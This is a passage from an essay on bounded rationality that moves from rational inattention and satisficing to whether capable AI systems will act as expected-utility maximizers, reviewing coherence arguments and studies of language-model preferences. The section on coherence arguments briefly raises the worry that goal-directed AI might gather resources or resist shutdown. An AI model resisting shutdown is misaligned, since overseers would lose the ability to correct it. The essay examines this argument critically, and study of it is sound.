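Dean and Neligh's best-fitting cost function has three parameters, while the mutual-information cost has one. One added parameter slows the response to rewards, and the other makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart. Both are reasonable, but Dean and Neligh chose them after seeing how the simpler model failed. If a theorist may always pick a new cost function, it is hard to see what the claim that people optimize adds.

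Caplin and Dean's conditions show that the general theory is not empty. But in the second experiment, the conditions required only that students lean towards the right answer and do no worse when rewards were higher, and Dean and Neligh call this setting "admittedly undemanding". The first experiment is better evidence because it found a surprising increase in choices of B, which rival theories rule out.

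The theory is so broad that accommodating satisficing is a rather weak reply to Simon. Dean and Neligh observe that satisficing can be optimal for a suitable cost of information, and therefore class it as a special case of rational inattention. Simon could reply that the cost function was chosen to produce satisficing. To make the claim interesting, someone would have to measure the cost separately and show that it has the required form.

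Maćkowiak and colleagues defend mutual information as a convenient benchmark and argue that many predictions, such as that people learn more about what matters more to them, hardly depend on the choice of cost function. That is fair, but such predictions also do little to distinguish optimal attention from a rough habit of attending to important things. A more promising approach is to work out what each family of cost functions implies before looking at the data, as *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) does for a broad family that includes mutual information.

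### Costly information and costly reasoning

Rational inattention also leaves out much of what Simon meant by limited rationality. He was concerned with people who have the facts but cannot work out what follows from them. The chess player sees the whole board, and Savage's bettor knows enough to determine any digit of π. An ideal reasoner would already be certain of the digit and so would have no information to acquire.

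A modeller can get around this by treating the bettor as uncertain, much as Lipman did with his agent, and giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. Learning the digit then costs λ·ln 10, or about 2.3λ. But the cost is the same for the tenth digit as for the trillionth, although the tenth takes a moment to look up or compute and the trillionth takes an enormous calculation. The modeller could assign a different λ to each digit, but then λ alone would describe how hard it is to think.

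Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that the theory might serve as a proxy for "directed thinking", in which people produce the signals in their own minds. They also explain when mutual information is a suitable cost. If a student could ask somebody who knew, "Are there more red balls or blue ones?", then 49 balls against 51 would be as easy as 10 against 90. That is true only because somebody else has already done the counting. Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of the cost of producing an answer, though it works well for the cost of getting one that already exists in a convenient form.

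### Who decides what to notice?

Even where information is the only obstacle, the agent must find the best way to attend to it. The driver has to know the odds, the payoffs and her own cost of attention, and then solve for P(a), which has no general formula. The model assigns no cost to any of this. In Conlisk's terms, she solves F(P) optimally, and the regress starts again once the cost of solving it is counted.

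In their survey, Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that rational inattention is an "as-if model". A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at, and she may have learned this from experience without calculating it. Evolution could also have shaped what people attend to. They concede that the theory suits new, one-off decisions less well. For example, drivers know where to look for road signs, but probably not what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control.

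This reply stops the regress, but it makes optimal attention depend on practice, which seems to produce it only sometimes. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the disadvantage of having less time for later ones. Strong players balanced the two, while weak players spent too long on their moves. Players also strayed further from the optimum when they had less time. These results fit the claim that people learn to allocate attention, although the strong players may have been better at it from the start.

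Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked people what they would pay to make a task easier. Such help becomes more valuable as the reward for accuracy rises, so people who understand their own costs of attention should raise their offers to match. In every experiment participants' offers rose, but by too little, and experience and feedback did not reliably correct this. A person can therefore pass Caplin and Dean's test, which requires only that some cost function would make the behaviour optimal, and still misjudge their own costs.

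### The same formula from random search

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, take the regress more seriously. They reject metareasoning as a formal account of bounded rationality because of it, but arrive at a formula very close to Matějka and McKay's.

They get there by giving up the idea that the agent weighs the cost. Their agent tries to maximize utility, runs out of time or energy at a moment it could not foresee, and has to act on what it has found so far. To an outside observer, the result looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and the cost of deliberation. To put a number on that cost, they picture deliberation as drawing options at random until one falls in a target set. They require the cost to depend only on the probability of hitting the target, to be higher for less probable targets, and to add up when the search proceeds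 in stages. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, and it leads to a chance of choosing option x that is proportional to

Q(x)·exp(αU(x)).

Here Q(x) is the probability of choosing x before any deliberation, U(x) is the utility of x, and α corresponds to 1/λ. The main difference is that Q is given in advance, whereas the rationally inattentive agent optimizes P(a).

The logarithm makes this an odd measure of effort. It counts a search that takes a million draws on average as only twice the effort of one that takes a thousand, although the longer search would take a thousand times as long if the agent drew one option at a time. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their measure relates to computing time and memory.

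A simple procedure produces these probabilities, and Ortega and colleagues describe it as a form of satisficing. The agent draws an option from Q and accepts it with probability exp(α(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Suppose the driver does this with equal odds and α = 1. She thinks of a road at random, checks it, and takes it if it is clear. If it is jammed, she takes it anyway with probability 0.37, and otherwise starts again. She ends up on the clear road 73 percent of the time, as does the driver who optimized her attention.

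"As if" arguments therefore work in both directions. If a satisficer behaves as if she were optimally inattentive, then an optimally inattentive driver also behaves as if she were satisficing, so this behaviour cannot show which process produced it. The two processes lead to different behaviour when the main road is clear on 75 percent of mornings. The optimizer then never takes the back road, whereas a random searcher who thinks of the main road 75 percent of the time still takes the back road on 48 percent of the mornings when that road is clear. Most of Dean and Neligh's students who should have stopped looking behaved more like the searcher, although some screens may have been easy enough to be worth a look.

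Random search does not completely escape the regress, because something has to set α and U\*, just as something has to set a satisficer's aspiration level.

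## Whether capable AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility

In an AI system, training sets the standards and stopping points that habit or evolution sets in a person. Some writers expect the result to be close to a maximizer, whatever method the system uses to choose. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument, and the philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined it in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

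1. Training and competition remove AI systems that others can exploit or that waste resources.
2. An agent that nobody can exploit chooses as if it maximized expected utility.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility.

The second premise relies on a representation theorem, which proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility. There are usually four axioms:

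- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that the alternative outcome is the same in both gambles.
- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

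The theorem itself is not about exploitation. To show that an agent can be exploited for violating any of the axioms, proponents need a money pump for each one, like the pump that cost Ann three cents.

The first premise is Friedman's selection argument with training in place of the market. In some ways training selects better than the market, since it gives a system a lot of practice and prompt feedback, two of the conditions Conlisk thought learning needed. But training selects for reward on the training tasks, just as the market selects for wealth, and it may not find the best policy even for those tasks. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum outside small problems. It can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of having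 done so.

### Can any behaviour count as maximizing?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion may not rule out any behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximizes utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. Ann's choices can be explained the same way, because she might want a cherry at noon, a banana at one o'clock and an apple at two. If every behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories, then maximizing one doesn't imply that a capable AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, for instance by gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

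A language model gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score u, and then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show that an agent who maximized u plus a certain kind of random noise would choose with exactly these probabilities. Every such model, even one that writes nonsense, therefore acts as if it maximizes utility plus noise. This does not show that its choices are consistent with one another, which Buchanan and Foster tested by experiment.

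Yudkowsky replied to Shah that the argument was never meant to rest on the theorem alone. He argued that when training scores strategies by their later outcomes, a strategy that spends resources only to end up where it started scores poorly, and that natural selection works on animals in much the same way. He concluded that the agents these processes produce mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Shah agreed that people would probably build goal-directed systems, but pointed out that this conclusion depends on facts about people and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

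Yudkowsky's reply also works only if the system's preferences are almost entirely about outcomes. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where he started, with less money, but he wanted the trip. Developers train AI systems partly on how they behave along the way, such as whether they are polite and refuse harmful requests. A system that gives up resources to behave in those ways is not necessarily making a mistake.

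The claim that an AI maximizes utility can be tested if the observer decides beforehand what the utility depends on. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models this way. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, it buys two apples and four bananas, although four apples and two bananas would have cost only $8. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two bananas, although the first basket would now cost only $8. If more fruit is always better, no utility function over baskets can explain both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, either between two choices or across a longer chain of them, some utility function explains the whole set.

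On a common index of consistency, the fruit buyer would score 0.8 out of 1. Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, averaged above 0.997, better than people in similar experiments. But the test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to choose inconsistently.

### Agents that do not rank everything

Even when the outcomes are fixed, the second premise has a gap. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem proves the claim proponents need, that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The closest result, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

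The doubtful axiom is completeness, which says that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose Ben cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo. If he were indifferent, an extra $100 a year in Lisbon would make him prefer that job. It does not, so his preferences are incomplete. If he starts with the Lisbon job and the extra $100, he might swap it for the Oslo job and then swap that for the Lisbon job without the $100, which leaves him worse off by his own ranking.

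But Ben's preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. He can protect himself by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Thornley showed that this rule never forces Ben to act against a preference if his strict preferences are transitive and he can foresee the offers and his own later choices. Ben is then safe from this money pump, although no utility function represents his preferences.

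Bales suspects that the argument for completeness still succeeds if the aim is to predict what an AI will do rather than to describe how it decides. He has a point, because someone who saw only a few of Ben's choices might well think he had a full ranking. But whether Ben accepts the plain Lisbon job depends on what he has already turned down. An observer could describe him as a maximizer only by letting utility depend on the history of offers, and the same freedom let the twitching robot count as a maximizer.

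### A pressure of unknown strength

Bales rejects the argument mainly for other reasons. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of disaster and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That looks foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because the penny buys a little safety.

He also doubts that competent systems have to be unexploitable. Suppose the three members of a company board rank three plans as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet boards that vote this way run successful companies. Someone can exploit such a cycle only if they know about it and control the things being traded. Swindlers usually rely on false information instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Making a system's preferences consistent also takes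 effort that developers could spend on, say, teaching it how financial markets work.

Bales thinks a weaker claim may still be true. Training probably pushes AI systems towards unexploitable behaviour, mostly in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. To predict anything from this, one also needs independent evidence about their utility functions.

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that AI systems face pressure to become more goal-directed, without claiming to prove that they will. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 had bought. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this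 sequence, but if it internally values gym access and money and weighs them differently in each comparison, both the program and its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency, and more consistent rivals have an advantage over it. Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next achieves less.

This is a good answer to Shah, but it means giving up the "as if" defence. The twitching robot is under pressure to change only if its internal preferences conflict, and its behaviour alone may not reveal whether they do. Grace, like Simon, has to look at how the agent chooses. She also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made human beings coherent, although engineers can sometimes work faster than evolution.

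### How consistent are language models?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They found that a single utility function fitted the choices better as models became more capable. These were stated preferences, since the choices had no consequences.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 900 pairs of Quora-style questions. Each model had to pick one question from a pair and answer it. More capable models produced fewer cycles like Ann's, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles.

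Part of this trend comes from position bias, the tendency of some models, often weaker ones, to choose an option because of its place on the page. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a version based only on ranks was no longer statistically significant. For a second set of choices, between work tasks from different industries, leaving out the most biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues still count position bias as incoherence. That is fair if the worry is exploitation, because someone exploiting a model can choose the order of the offers, but less fair if the claim is that capable models develop consistent values, since they may only have stopped responding to the layout.

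Buchanan and Foster found a similar mixture when twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The models were almost perfectly transitive and rejected investments that were worse in every way. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one over another. This matters most when two options are nearly equal, because a small shift can then reverse the choice.

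MINT Research took 100 options from Mazeika and colleagues and made each one better or worse in a single respect. A model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved A over B. The models did not always do this, and MINT Research concluded that they "have some way to go" before they are fully coherent. But a model that is forced to choose has to pick something whether its ranking is contradictory or has a gap like Ben's, so its choices cannot show which it has.

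### Do the fitted preferences predict anything else?

Friedman held that a hypothesis must specify where it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the best test so far of where a language model's fitted utilities apply. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting.

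They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

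| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6) |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

The prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of any model's work on any task. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and models did no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize.

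The direct appeals improved the models' work, so a defender of maximization cannot say that the models were already doing their best. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did worse when the prize was harmful, so the promised outcome affected them in some cases. Training against harmful requests might explain that effect without any weighing of outcomes. The models might also resemble a professional translator, who does not work harder for clients whose causes she likes. That would be sensible, but a ranking of world outcomes would then explain little about how she works.

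The hypothesis that these models maximize a fitted utility function holds for choices between described outcomes, where it was fitted, but fails for the quality of their writing. Friedman's falling-body formula likewise holds only under some conditions. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and preferences might still guide behaviour in other settings, such as long tasks in which a model chooses its own next step.

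### Systematic and erratic failures

Whether a capable system maximizes also affects how it will fail. An effective maximizer with the wrong goal should keep pushing towards that goal, so its failures would be systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested models on the same questions at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

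Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The erratic share of a model's error is variance divided by total error.

The erratic share of errors rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions in science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Model size had a mixed effect. Within Qwen3, a family of open models, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less erratic than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

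Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, apparently because they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

These results are evidence against the view that a capable AI will fail only by efficiently pursuing the wrong goal. But most of the tests had known right answers, so they measured reasoning more than goals, and a maximizer that miscalculates can also give erratic answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could become the main source of error if developers reward the wrong thing in training. The main models they tested date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

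Erratic errors are easier to correct than systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 left about 1/32 of the variance. Averaging does not reduce bias, and it is rarely possible when a system acts in the world and cannot undo its first attempt.

### When should a model stop thinking?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes time and computation, so it faces the house seller's problem of how long to think. Training gives the model a tendency to stop, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer builds the stopping point into the program. The model therefore does not usually solve the problem again for each question.

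Hägele and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how well this works. Models reason longer on questions they are less likely to get right, which suggests that they roughly match effort to difficulty. But when the same model answered the same question many times, the runs longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, and their errors were considerably more erratic.

The extra thought may have been useful even though the long runs were only as accurate as the short ones. A model that stops sensibly will continue when its first attempt has not settled the question, so its long runs will tend to be the ones that started badly, and the extra thought may have raised their accuracy to that of the others. Testing this would require cutting the long runs short and comparing the answers. Raising the limit on reasoning did improve accuracy, so additional thought helped in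 at least some cases.

Wang and colleagues gave models a choice between doing a number of items and doing twice as many. At the same length of output, models chose the smaller job more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. A theorist who assumed that the models were simply saving computation would mispredict these choices, because they depend on the kind of work as well as the amount.

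Greater capability should bring some choices closer to the best available. Reasoning takes fewer resources, so a system can do more of it, and further training can remove mistakes that reduce reward. Andrews describes supporting evidence from Tak and colleagues in 2026. In that work, language models often violated the axioms of expected utility, but those that reasoned at greater length did so less.

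Some problems are too large for even a capable AI system to solve exactly. Rawat describes the "curse of dimensionality", which limits exact methods for planning a sequence of decisions. If a situation has 20 features with ten possible values each, an exact method must evaluate 10²⁰ situations. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only three more features in the same time, and many real decisions involve far more than 23 features.
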